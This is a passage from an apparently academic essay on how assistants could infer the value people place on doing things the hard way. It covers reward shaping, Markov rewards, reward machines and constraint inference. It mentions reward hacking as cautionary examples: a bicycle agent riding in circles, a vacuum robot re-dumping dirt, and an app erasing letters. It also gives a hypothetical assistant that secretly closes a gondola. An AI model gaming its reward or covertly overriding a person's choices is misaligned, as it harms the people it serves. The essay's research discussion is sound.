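Suppose the walker's path forks ten times on the way up, and a wrong turn at any fork would waste 5 units of effort, as much as passing up the gondola does. The walker passes the gondola and then takes every fork correctly. An outcome-only model must use a single β for the one bad choice and the ten good ones. The best-fitting β is about 0.46, which gives the full set of choices a probability of about 3.5 percent. If the walker has ruled out the gondola and β is 1, the probability is about 94 percent. The forks make it much harder to dismiss the climb as noise, and algorithms that learn a person's rules from behaviour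 can use the same kind of evidence.

But a walker with no money for the gondola would also take every fork correctly, so an observer can tell from the pattern that the person is keeping to the path, but not why. Chu and Schulz could conclude more because the easy pencils were in plain view and the instructions changed while the options stayed the same. An assistant might find a similar contrast in someone's history. If the walker usually climbs but takes the gondola when a friend at the top needs a jacket, they obviously know about the gondola and can afford it. They are also less likely to be climbing out of habit, though they could still be training for a race.

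It can also be hard to tell what the constraint is. Seven of the children in the sticker game went round the spiral more than once. One of them went round five times, at one point putting the stickers back in the box to go round again. These children kept to the path, which is what the researchers measured, but they did not take the shortest way along it. An observer could suppose that their rule was to go round twice, or five times, but an observer with enough freedom to invent rules can make any behaviour look efficient. Schachner and Carey's Bayesian argument addresses this problem. A rule that is simple, or that many people follow, should get a higher prior probability than one made up to fit a single child. Chu and Schulz acknowledge that children may have had private rules, such as opening every other drawer, that would have looked like disorder to anyone else.

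The researchers also named play in their instructions, so the children may partly have been showing what they thought "play" meant. Chu and Schulz doubt this, because the children made up their own constraints on the spot. People will seldom tell an assistant that they are playing, but it may get a similar hint when someone opens a crossword app or books a bowling lane.

Even a clear refusal of the easier way may reflect commitment to a plan rather than a preference for the process. Chu (2023), in *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism*, found that both adults and young children stick with a goal they have chosen when an easier one is available. A walker who decided at breakfast to climb might turn down the gondola at noon only because they had already decided to climb.

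### Rituals, signals and showing off

The reason for an inefficient action can be social. Bas and Mascaro (2023), in *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, showed 15-month-olds two characters who took equally long and winding paths to a target. Walls left one character no shorter route, while the other ignored a much shorter one. Sixteen infants saw a third character only watch, and later expected it to approach the efficient character. Another sixteen saw the third character copy both paths, and expected it to approach the inefficient one.

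Bas and Mascaro reason that two people may take the same efficient route because it is the best one, but are unlikely to take the same pointless detour by chance. The infants seem to have read the copied detour as a sign of a social bond. Pilgrims walking together up the mountain past the gondola might be keeping a tradition. They could value the walk as much as any climber does, but for its meaning to the group rather than its difficulty, so a new and harder path would not appeal to them.

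Cooperation can also explain inefficiency. For example, a fast climber who keeps stopping may just be waiting for a friend. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* cites evidence that 12-month-olds stop expecting each agent to be efficient when two agents coordinate on a shared goal.

People may also read a strange movement as a message. *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* (Royka, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that people tend to see movements as communicative when they are repetitive and unlikely to serve any outside goal, as with waving. One person who watched Tim hop back and forth with his star said he probably wanted others to notice it.

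Some people choose difficulty to look good. In two experiments with 400 participants in total, people handicapped themselves more often when doing so was unlikely to affect the outcome and would make them seem more competent to a naive observer (Xiang, Gershman and Gerstenberg, 2024, *A signaling theory of self-handicapping*). A climber with this motive would refuse the gondola in front of friends and take every fork correctly, just like one who loves the climb. But the climber who wants to look good might accept a ride halfway up if nobody was watching.

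## Writing process value into a reward function

The earlier calculations added the walker's process value to the utility of climbing as a single number, 8, which is enough for one choice between two options. But a Markov decision process divides the climb into many small steps, so a designer has to decide which steps earn the 8 and what the reward depends on. A small reward for every step upwards may not express any process value.

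### Rewards along the way

Suppose the summit is 800 metres above the gondola station, and the reward is 1 point for every 100 metres gained and −1 for every 100 metres lost. The path rises 300 metres, drops 100 and then rises 600, so the climber earns 3 − 1 + 6 = 8 points. The gondola passenger gains 800 metres and also earns 8. Every route from the station to the summit earns the same total, because the heights along the way cancel out (the sum "telescopes") and leave only the height at the end minus the height at the start. So although this reward gives points for height gained along the way, it gives the climber no extra credit for climbing.

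Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a more general result. They were studying reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to help an agent learn its way to a distant goal. Each state s has a number Φ(s), its potential, and moving from s to s′ earns a bonus:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start). If final states have a potential of 0, only −Φ(start) is left, which is the same for every route. Height works as a potential if the designer measures it from the summit, which puts the summit at 0 and the station at −8. Such a bonus never changes which policies are best. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged in every environment.

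Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on this result, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example of an unsafe bonus. A bicycle loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. One move forward and one move back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle does better by going round in circles than by finishing. If moves away from the goal also lose 3 points, going forward and back loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus. The slides quote a real case from 1998. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for cycling away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

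Process value has to be a kind of reward that shaping designers try to avoid. If the climb is worth more than the gondola ride, two routes with the same start and end must have different totals, and no potential function can produce that difference. Effort also differs between the routes, though, and an outcome-only model already includes it. The walker's climb is worth −6 for effort and 8 for process, or 2 in total. Someone who finds the climb effortless and gives it a process value of 2 would have the same total and make the same choices between the path and the gondola. If a friend offered to carry their packs and halve the effort, the offer would be worth 3 to the walker and nothing to the other person.

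Some rewards along the way cannot be inferred from a person's noisy choices. A potential-based bonus lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so it cancels out of the noisy-choice formula. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that even unlimited observations of such choices cannot reveal the bonus. Asking people to compare whole trajectories from the same starting point does not reveal it either, but asking them to compare parts of trajectories can help. The first 400 metres, for example, are worth 4 points to someone who earns points by the metre and nothing to someone who only wants the summit. An assistant choosing a route can ignore this difference, since both people rank the routes the same.

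Skalse and colleagues describe another ambiguity that matters for an assistant. Suppose a crossword solver solves half of the hard clues she tries. Solving a clue may be worth 4 to her and failing worth 0, or the attempt may be worth 2 however it ends. Both rewards average 2 per clue, so they predict the same behaviour. Now suppose an assistant offers hints that make success certain. The reward per clue should rise to 4 if she values solving, but stay at 2 if she values the attempt. Skalse and colleagues report that when the results of actions change, a learned reward can be almost arbitrary for the actions affected. This applies to rewards that depend on the person's state, the action she takes and what it leads to.

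Neither of these rewards accounts for the possibility that the hint spoils the clue. A reward can do so only if it depends on what the assistant does.

### Who did the work

A reward that depends only on the state of a crossword grid gives the same value to a grid the solver completed and one the app filled in. The reward in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' assistance games can give them different values because it has the form R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the human's action and a_R is the robot's. A designer could include a value of θ for which a correct letter is worth 1 if the solver enters it and 0 if the app does.

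The app shares the solver's reward, so with this reward it would gain by creating more work for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention an example from a textbook by Russell and Norvig, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The crossword app could similarly erase correct letters so that the solver could enter them again. Each re-entered letter would add to the reward, even though she would be furious. To prevent this, the reward has to count each letter only once, which requires a record of what she has already entered.

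Whoever enters an answer may also not be the one who found it. Suppose the app displays the word "heron" and the solver types it in a minute later. The app does nothing while she types, so both act just as they would if she had worked out the answer alone. A solver with a broken wrist might instead work out the whole puzzle herself and dictate her answers to the app, which would enter every letter.

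In both cases, something that happened earlier matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the human and the robot can achieve the best possible result even if the robot considers only the current state and its probabilities for θ. So if the solver cares about an earlier hint, the designer has to make the hint part of the state.

### What happened earlier

A Markov reward depends on the current state and action, and sometimes on the next state, but not on anything earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks such a reward can express. They considered tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and for each kind they found tasks that no Markov reward can express. For example, the task might be for an agent on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever it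 chooses. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

Suppose a knitter is happy to make both sleeves of a sweater by hand or both by machine, but wants them to match. The state records which sleeve comes next, but not how she made the first one. A Markov reward then has four numbers: h₁ and m₁ for making the first sleeve by hand or by machine, and h₂ and m₂ for the second.

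| Plan | Total reward |
|---|---|
| **Both by hand** | h₁ + h₂ |
| **Both by machine** | m₁ + m₂ |
| **Hand, then machine** | h₁ + m₂ |
| **Machine, then hand** | m₁ + h₂ |

The values of the two matching plans add up to h₁ + h₂ + m₁ + m₂, and so do the values of the two mixed plans. So no choice of the four numbers can make both matching plans worth more than both mixed plans. Abel and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent must use each of two actions in exactly one of two states.

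Abel and colleagues also developed a fairly fast way to check whether a suitable reward exists. Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm finds every policy that differs from one of them by a single action. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities, to look for a reward that makes the acceptable policies better than these near misses. If no such reward exists, the task is inexpressible. They tried this on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

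However, many preferences about how to reach a goal do not need memory. In another experiment, the acceptable policies reached a goal while being extremely careful near a fire. The usual reward, 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different behaviour, but the algorithm found a Markov reward that produced exactly the caution required. A Markov reward can express avoiding a gondola station just as easily.

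One of their theorems is more worrying for assistants. Even if a task can be expressed as a reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them. A designer could find one reward that perfectly describes someone's wishes before an assistant arrives and another that does so afterwards, but none that works in both cases.

These limits depend on what the state contains, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out. The knitter's preference is easy to express if the state records how she made the first sleeve, since the reward can then be 10 for a second sleeve that matches it. Klassen's slides describe a grid where an agent must pick up numbered flags in order, and the designers added the flags it had already collected to the state.

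More memory does not solve every problem. In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, the task is to prefer one of two policies that differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Both lead to identical histories, so no reward for what happens can separate them. A climber might have this kind of preference if she cares about being the sort of person who would refuse a helicopter, even on a mountain where nobody will ever offer one.

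### Building the memory

A reward machine is a common way to add memory. It has a few internal states, moves between them when certain events happen, and gives out rewards. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a miner has to find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then go to the market. The reward is 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. The miner goes to the same market either way, so the machine's internal state has to record which one the miner found. The reward is Markov again if the state includes both the situation in the world and the machine's internal state. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) trains agents on this combined state, which makes it possible to use ordinary reinforcement learning.

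A small reward machine is enough for the walker. It starts in a state called "on foot" and switches permanently to "has ridden" if the walker boards the gondola. At the summit, it gives a reward of 10 in the "on foot" state (2 for the summit and 8 for the climb) and 2 in the "has ridden" state. It then moves to a state that gives no more reward that day, so the walker has no reason to ride down and climb up again. A designer would omit this last state for someone like the child who went round the spiral five times. An ordinary reward machine always gives the same reward for the same events, whereas a stochastic one can vary it, which would suit a climb that is better on some days than others.

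This machine pays for the climb only when the walker reaches the top. That suits a person who values achievement, but someone who values the effort itself should earn the 8 gradually and keep what they have earned if they turn back. Both would earn the same from a completed climb, so a record of successful days would not distinguish them. But suppose there is a 70 percent chance that rain will force them back halfway, after 3 units of effort. The day is then worth this much, ignoring the walk down:

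- **All 8 at the summit:** 0.3 × (10 − 6) + 0.7 × (0 − 3) = −0.9
- **The 8 spread along the path:** 0.3 × (10 − 6) + 0.7 × (4 − 3) = 1.9

If staying at home is worth 0, the person who wants the achievement should stay home when rain is forecast, but the person who values the effort should still go out.

How much memory is needed depends on what the person cares about. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) gives a general rule for combining histories. Two histories can share a memory state if they led to the same physical situation, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and they remain equivalent after any further step they share. Combining every pair that meets these conditions gives the smallest memory that can express the preferences.

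For a crossword with 30 clues, the amount of memory a reward function needs depends on what the solver cares about. If she cares only about whether she had any help, two memory states are enough. If she cares how many clues she needed help with, it needs 31. If she cares which clues they were, it needs 2³⁰, or more than a billion. Her preference also affects how an assistant should behave. If she wants a completely unaided grid, the first hint ruins everything she cared about, so the assistant should be very reluctant to give it but can give later hints freely. If she cares about the number of hints, the later ones matter too.

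Haskell starts with a person's preferences and works out how much memory is needed to represent them, but an assistant also has to infer the preferences. If the assistant has too little memory, it cannot represent what the solver wants, however long it watches her, but if it has too much, it may need far more examples than she will ever provide.

Under some further conditions, Haskell separates memory that affects what people expect from memory that affects what they like. Suppose a walker was stuck in the gondola for an hour last month and has walked ever since. They may expect another breakdown, or they may have found that they enjoy walking. An assistant could correct the expectation by telling them that the gondola has a new motor, but that wouldn't help someone who now prefers to walk.

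### Choosing a game and then playing it

Memory allows a reward to depend on whether someone kept to a rule, but it does not capture why they accepted the rule. The reason matters when the help offered breaks no rules. Nguyen thinks it would be reasonable to refuse free racquetball lessons, even though the rules allow them. If the reward were 1 for winning, and everything the rules of racquetball forbid were banned, an assistant maximizing that reward would still recommend the lessons.

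A model with two levels can explain the refusal. On the upper level, a person chooses a goal g and a set of permitted means M. On the lower level, they pursue the goal as well as they can with those means:

- **Upper level:** choose g and M to maximize W, the value of the play that results.
- **Lower level:** choose actions from M to maximize the chance of achieving g.

W can include anything the person wants from playing, such as achievement, absorption or exercise. In Nguyen's case, suppose it depends on how even the match is:

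W = 4p(1 − p)

Suppose the value of playing is 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability that Nguyen wins. The formula is an illustration and does not come from Nguyen. The value is 1 when the players are evenly matched and falls to 0 when either is certain to win. If the lessons raise his chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, they lower the value of playing from 1 to 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64. Under this reward function he should refuse them, while someone who plays only to win should accept.

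| Chance of winning | Value when playing only to win | Value when playing for an even match |
|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| **50%** | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **80%** | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| **95%** | 0.95 | 0.19 |

Nguyen would accept lessons if he were the weaker player. If he won only 30 percent of the time, lessons that made the match even would raise its value from 0.84 to 1. An assistant that saw him refuse lessons when the players were evenly matched would therefore be wrong to conclude that he dislikes coaching.

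Many players want both to win and to have a good match. If winning has a weight of w and an even match has a weight of 1 − w, the lessons that raise Nguyen's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent change the total value by 0.3w − 0.36(1 − w), which is positive when w is above about 0.55. If he refuses the lessons, that suggests his w is below about 0.55, but he may still care about winning.

If the player's reward were 4p(1 − p) throughout the match, a player who was well ahead would gain by missing an easy shot, because this would make the result less certain. The ten-year-old who gave his father money to keep a game of Monopoly going behaved rather like this, but most players don't. In the two-level model, the goal stays fixed once the match begins, so the player tries to win every point and considers how evenly matched the players are only when choosing an opponent or deciding whether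 to take lessons.

Nguyen's "flickering agent" lies in between, because going easier on a miserable friend amounts to briefly returning to the upper level. A designer would have to decide how often the agent does this. The weight w may also change during a match, since Camp observes that people can slip into playing to win.

An observer who uses one reward for everything Nguyen does will probably infer from his play that he wants to win, and treat the refusal as noise. If the observer uses two levels instead, Nguyen's shots are evidence about g and M, and his decisions off the court are evidence about W. The observer still has to estimate M from what Nguyen does and avoids doing.

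### Can the process be part of the outcome?

An economist might say that none of this is necessary, because the walker does want an outcome: to be at the summit having climbed there. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguishes culmination outcomes, the final results alone, from comprehensive outcomes, which include how the results came about. The walker and the gondola passenger reach the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive ones. The outcome-only model includes only culmination outcomes.

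Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that people's preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who makes the choice. Suppose an assistant knows the walker loves climbing and secretly arranges for the gondola to close. The walker takes the same path with the same effort, but no longer chooses it over the ride. This could matter a great deal if Chu and Schulz are right that children may enjoy choosing the effort more than the effort itself. Sen also points out that people sometimes have to choose before they have made up their minds, so a walker who lets the last gondola leave may not have decided that climbing is better.

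Sen thinks a suitable theory of maximizing can include such concerns, and the mathematics supports this. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) defines outcomes as whole histories of an agent's actions and observations. If someone can rank all the histories consistently, a utility function can represent the ranking. The economist is therefore right that process value is compatible with maximizing utility. The reward machine for the walker describes a comprehensive outcome.

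But this description fits the upper level of the two-level model better than the lower one. When Nguyen turns down the lessons, he may well be choosing a comprehensive outcome, such as an evening of close games. During a rally, he wants to win the point whether or not it takes a good struggle.

Inference is a bigger problem. If outcomes are whole histories, two different actions can never lead to the same outcome, because their histories include different actions, and two different days can't either, because each day adds to the history. An observer can then learn nothing about the eleventh day from ten climbs unless they assume that the climbs share some feature the walker values. That feature could be going on foot, but it could also be wearing a blue hat, if the walker wore it every time.

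*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that in any environment, every policy is optimal under some reward function, even if the reward can't depend on the whole history. One such function gives 0 for every action the policy takes and −1 for every other action. This resembles the absurd explanation that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, in which a person finds whatever they do rewarding. A reward that can depend on the whole history can also explain a person who behaves differently every day.

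This is compatible with the limits that Abel and colleagues found, because making one policy the best is much easier than ranking several correctly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* considers 12 strict rankings of the four policies in a small environment, and Markov rewards can produce only six of them. A person's opinion of the options they did not choose can therefore rule out rewards that fit everything they did. An assistant could ask the walker to rank climbing, taking the gondola, riding it halfway, and staying at home.

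The observer still needs strong prior beliefs about which features of a history are likely to matter. Sensible candidates are who did the work, whether they had help and which means they avoided, because many people care about these features and they apply to many activities. A preference for one exact sequence of steps should start with a much lower probability. Ten climbs on the same path are equally consistent with valuing going on foot and with valuing only that exact sequence of steps. If a landslide closed the path and left a longer one open, someone who values going on foot would probably take the longer one, but someone who values only the old sequence would have no reason to.

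## Learning self-imposed rules from behaviour

Constraint inference is the closest existing method for estimating which ways of reaching a goal a person has ruled out. It assumes a reward function and infers which states or actions the person treats as forbidden. Engineers developed it mainly for safety, for example so that a self-driving car could learn from human drivers how much distance to keep. It could also be used to infer the constitutive rules of a game.

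### Finding what people avoid

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version that many later methods build on. The observer has to know how the environment works and what reward the person is after, which is usually something simple like reaching a place by a short route. The noisy-choice formula then applies to whole trajectories:

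P(ξ) = exp(β · R(ξ)) / Z

Here ξ is a trajectory the environment allows, and R(ξ) is its total reward. Z is the sum of exp(β · R(ξ)) over all allowed trajectories.

Forbidding something removes every trajectory that includes it. This makes Z smaller, so the remaining trajectories become more probable. The rewards are fixed, so the observer can make the person's behaviour more probable only by shrinking Z. The best constraint, C*, is therefore the one that removes the most probability without contradicting anything the person did:

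C* = the C that maximizes P(trajectories removed by C), provided that C removes no observed trajectory

With the earlier costs of 1 for the gondola and 6 for the climb, and β at 1, the probability of taking the gondola on any one trip is 99.3 percent. Forbidding the gondola leaves only the path, so the probability of ten climbs in a row rises from about 2 in 10²² to 1.

If any constraint were allowed, the best one would always forbid everything the person had not done. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by building the constraint from small pieces, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature (a property that several actions can share, such as using a motor). The algorithm adds the piece that removes the most probability, recalculates, and repeats. This greedy search may miss the best combination of pieces, but it always removes at least 63 percent as much probability as the best combination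 of the same size.

The search stops when adding another constraint would hardly improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour. Scobee and Sastry measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Forbidding the gondola lowers it from about 5 to 0, far more than the 0.1 improvement they required in their main tests. The divergence depends on the proportion of times the person does each thing, not on the number of observations, so a single climb would be enough for the algorithm to forbid the gondola. In their simulations, the algorithm inferred more false constraints when it learned from fewer trajectories.

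Features let the algorithm learn general rules. Suppose a bus also goes to the summit, at a cost of 2. Forbidding only the gondola raises the probability of a climb from 0.5 to 1.8 percent, while forbidding motors raises it to 100 percent. The algorithm therefore chooses the rule about motors. But if the gondola is the only motorized way up, the two rules remove the same trajectories, and the record can't show whether the walker would accept a lift in a jeep.

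Scobee and Sastry also tested the algorithm on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm found the obstacle but also marked three allowed squares as forbidden. In a simulated grid, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because nobody heading for the bottom right corner would have wanted to make that move. Such omissions should matter less in games, because constitutive rules forbid the actions that an outcome-only model rates as most likely.

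### A rule and an obstacle look the same

Scobee and Sastry count both prohibited and impossible behaviour as constraints. They imagine a general model of cars that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h and accelerations of up to 12 m/s². A particular car stays below 100 km/h because of the speed limit, and below 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. Their algorithm would record both limits in the same way, although a better engine would raise only the acceleration limit.

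On the mountain, too, the rule "no gondola" gives ten climbs a probability of 1 whether the walker can't afford a ticket or has decided to do without one. Another hundred climbs would not change this. The algorithm would also learn "no harvester" for both of Hurka's farmers. It can recover the rule a player follows, but not whether the player has the lusory attitude.

The difference matters to a machine that is trying to help. Du, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation*, built a test in which a helper follows a simulated person, infers their goal and physical limits, and assists them. One person is a child who cannot reach above 1.5 metres, another uses a wheelchair and gets stuck behind furniture, and a third has a sixth of normal strength. The helper might move a sofa out of the way or help lift a heavy table. It does well if together they deliver a large share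 of the objects the person wanted to move.

Someone in a wheelchair who is stuck behind a sofa almost certainly wants it moved. But a helper that assumed people want every constraint removed would offer a hiker a ride up the mountain and give a crossword solver the answers. The algorithm infers a constraint from how much reward the person seems to lose by respecting it, so the constraints with the strongest evidence also look the most worth removing. In a game, these would be the rules that make it difficult, so the helper would be most likely to step in where it could do the most damage.

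Newer work still leaves out limits that people choose for themselves. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of simulated robots that carry an object together. One robot has a hidden limit, such as a joint that turns too slowly. A helper watches it work with a partner, then replaces that partner in a new task. The paper points out that an action the limited robot never takes may be impossible or just unnecessary. It doesn't consider that the robot may be avoiding the action by choice, but that omission is reasonable for a robot with a faulty joint.

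Their solution could still be useful for people. The helper also learns from the second robot, which has to make up for its partner's limits. With this evidence, the helper performed almost as well as one that knew the true limits. A walker's companions could provide similar evidence. If a woman walks to the summit and meets her husband, who took the luggage up in the gondola, she probably knew about the gondola and could have afforded to join him.

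### Rules with exceptions

People also break their own rules. If the walker takes the gondola once because a friend at the top needs a jacket, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can no longer infer a rule against taking it, however many climbs on foot are in the record. Soft constraints allow exceptions, and researchers use the term in two ways.

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, learn limits that hold on average. They give the example of a limit of 3 units of energy. As a hard constraint it applies to every trip, but as a soft constraint it applies only to the average over all trips. A crossword solver who allows herself an average of two hints per puzzle could similarly take five on Saturday if she takes few on other days. In symbols, the constraint is:

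E[Σ γᵗ · c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

The cost c might be 1 for each hint and 0 for everything else, γ is the discount factor, E means the average over many puzzles, and ε is the limit. If ε is the lowest possible cost, usually 0, the constraint is hard. To learn c, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the behaviour that earns the most reward under its current guess of c, then adjusts the guess so that this behaviour has a higher cost while the person's own behaviour stays within the limit.

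*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) instead treats a soft constraint as a penalty subtracted from the known reward for each violation. For example, if the walker climbs on nine days out of ten, a penalty of about 7.2 for taking the gondola fits the record.

A penalty of 8 would make the walker climb 95 percent of the time, and so would a process value of 8. To tell the two apart, an observer needs to see what the walker does when the options change. The table shows the chance of climbing if the summit is worth 2 and β is 1.

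| Model of the walker | Must choose the gondola or the path | Can also stay at home | Must choose, and snow raises the cost of climbing to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gondola forbidden** | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| **Penalty of 8 for the gondola** | 95% | 2% | 5% |
| **Process value of 8 for the climb** | 95% | 94% | 5% |

With either a ban or a penalty on the gondola, the climb is still worth 2 − 6 = −4, so the walker has no reason to climb and should nearly always stay at home. If the walker climbs every day anyway, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm will first infer that the gondola is forbidden and then that staying at home is forbidden too, which would mean the walker is being forced to climb. An observer can avoid this absurd conclusion by adding process value to the reward. Days when the walker could have stayed at home are therefore useful evidence, provided the observer has some independent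 idea of what the summit is worth to the walker. They could also help to distinguish a walker who loves climbing from one who is afraid of cable cars.

Snow on a person's usual route can help show whether they treat another route as banned or only penalised. This example is adapted from *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), whose title uses another name for constraint inference. In the survey, an agent takes a route worth 9 and avoids one worth 10. Either a constraint on the better route or a penalty slightly larger than 1 would explain this. If the usual route later becomes a little worse, the penalty may no longer be large enough to keep the agent off the other one, but the constraint still will. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also warns that a reward function with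 the constraints built into it may fail when the environment changes.

Some climbers would rather turn back in deep snow than take a gondola, but many others would be glad of the ride. An assistant that has only seen someone walk up on sunny days can't know which kind of climber they are, so it isn't obvious which choice it should predict.

### Learning the reward and the rule together

Constraint inference usually needs a known reward function, but when someone values the process, the observer has to infer the reward too. If the observer assumes that the person values only the outcome, the algorithm will infer a rule against the shorter method when the person just enjoys the longer one.

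Gaurav and colleagues decided against learning both rewards and constraints from behaviour because it is hard to say whether someone is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward or doing both. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that infinitely many combinations of the two can fit the same behaviour. In the most extreme combination, the person wants nothing and is forbidden to do anything except what they did. This fits every record of behaviour perfectly, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd planners.

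Scobee and Sastry's experiment with the volunteers suggests learning the reward before the constraint exists, but this doesn't help if the model values only outcomes. Suppose the walker climbed the mountain for years before anyone built the gondola. An outcome-only model would count the value of the climb as part of the summit's value, as in the earlier calculation. If the walker then ignored the new gondola, the algorithm would use that mistaken reward and infer that something had forbidden the gondola.

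*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) assumes that people want different things but obey the same constraints, like drivers who choose different routes but follow the same traffic rules. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, the method treats behaviour as unsafe unless it amounts to a mixture of the behaviour already observed. It doesn't require knowing what anybody wants, but it may forbid many harmless things that nobody happened to do.

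The assumption that everyone has the same constraints suits games with official rules. Golfers at a club all have to follow the same rules, whether they play for the exercise, the company or the trophy. The assumption suits crafts less well, because people set their own rules.

In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that learns shared constraints and personal preferences at the same time. They simulated two kinds of walker on a six-by-six grid. Both wanted to reach the same corner by a short route, but one liked walking on grass and the other liked rocks. Neither could enter the water. The algorithm received ten trajectories from each kind, shuffled together without labels. It repeatedly estimated which kind of walker had produced each trajectory, what each kind liked, and which squares were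 off limits to both.

It learned the two sets of preferences and correctly marked the water as forbidden. This is encouraging because liking grass on the way to a goal is a simple form of process value. But it also wrongly marked as forbidden several ordinary squares that neither walker had visited.

The method can treat something as a constraint only if everybody avoids it. If the record came from a climbing club whose members all love the path, the algorithm could wrongly decide that the gondola was forbidden. If the record also included some gondola passengers, the algorithm could no longer treat the gondola as a constraint, and someone who walked only because they couldn't afford the gondola would appear to prefer the path. Liu and colleagues describe another method, by Qiao and colleagues, that learns different constraints for different groups. It could represent the poor walker's situation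 correctly, but it assumes that the rewards are known.

Methods for learning constraints still usually start from a known reward. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) includes one in its definition of the task. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) also use a known reward in the main method of *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, though they consider an unknown reward in an appendix.

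Zhang and colleagues introduce a way to learn constraints without seeing anyone violate them. Some earlier methods needed a robot to try forbidden actions, or needed records of behaviour that might include violations. The new method uses safe demonstrations to learn how the robot moves, then generates similar trajectories that would have earned more reward. If the expert passed these up, they probably contain something forbidden. In simulated control tasks, this led to safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from a fixed set of records. The method is an advance for robots, but a person who loves climbing also passes up the gondola, even though it would earn more under a reward that counts only the outcome. The method would take this as evidence that the gondola is forbidden.

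### Several motives in one game

Another approach is to leave the rules alone and add more motives to the reward. Wang, Sun and Zheng (2018), in *Beyond Winning and Losing*, did this with three years of records from more than 70,000 players of *World of Warcraft*, an online game in which people fight monsters, complete quests and join groups called guilds. The records showed where each player was every ten minutes. The researchers chose five motives from an earlier survey of players and defined a measure for each:

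| Motive | Measure | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Advancement** | How fast the player gains levels | 0.40 |
| **Relationship** | Time in the current guild | 0.21 |
| **Teamwork** | Recent visits to areas with team activities | 0.16 |
| **Escapism** | Length of the session and days of continuous play | 0.12 |
| **Competition** | Visits to areas for fighting other players | 0.10 |

The method first estimates how good each action would be for someone who had only one of these motives. It then finds the weights on the motives that bring the players' actual choices closest to optimal. With these weights, it correctly predicted a player's next move between areas 56.5 percent of the time, compared with 45.9 percent for a model that included only advancement. The weights also differed in plausible ways between groups. For example, players at lower levels cared more about advancement, and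 guild members cared more about teamwork and relationships.

So these players were not just trying to advance as fast as possible, which is what an outcome-only model of the game would probably assume. But the measures don't fully reflect the motives they are named after. Someone who plays for six hours scores highly on escapism even if they spend the whole time on a tedious task for a reward at the end, like the person Steinhardt and Evans imagine. None of the five measures captures enjoyment of the quests themselves.

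Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. Some players spend hundreds of hours doing only quests and gain levels slowly. They may enjoy repeating the quests, or they may not know a better strategy, and the model does not reliably distinguish the two. If an assistant offered these players a guide to faster levelling, it would help those who don't know a better strategy but irritate those who enjoy the quests.

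### Invented games as programs

A fixed list of motives or features also can't describe a rule that someone has just made up. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) represent invented goals as short computer programs. They put participants in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. They excluded unclear, duplicate and unsuitable games, then translated the remaining 98 into programs by hand.

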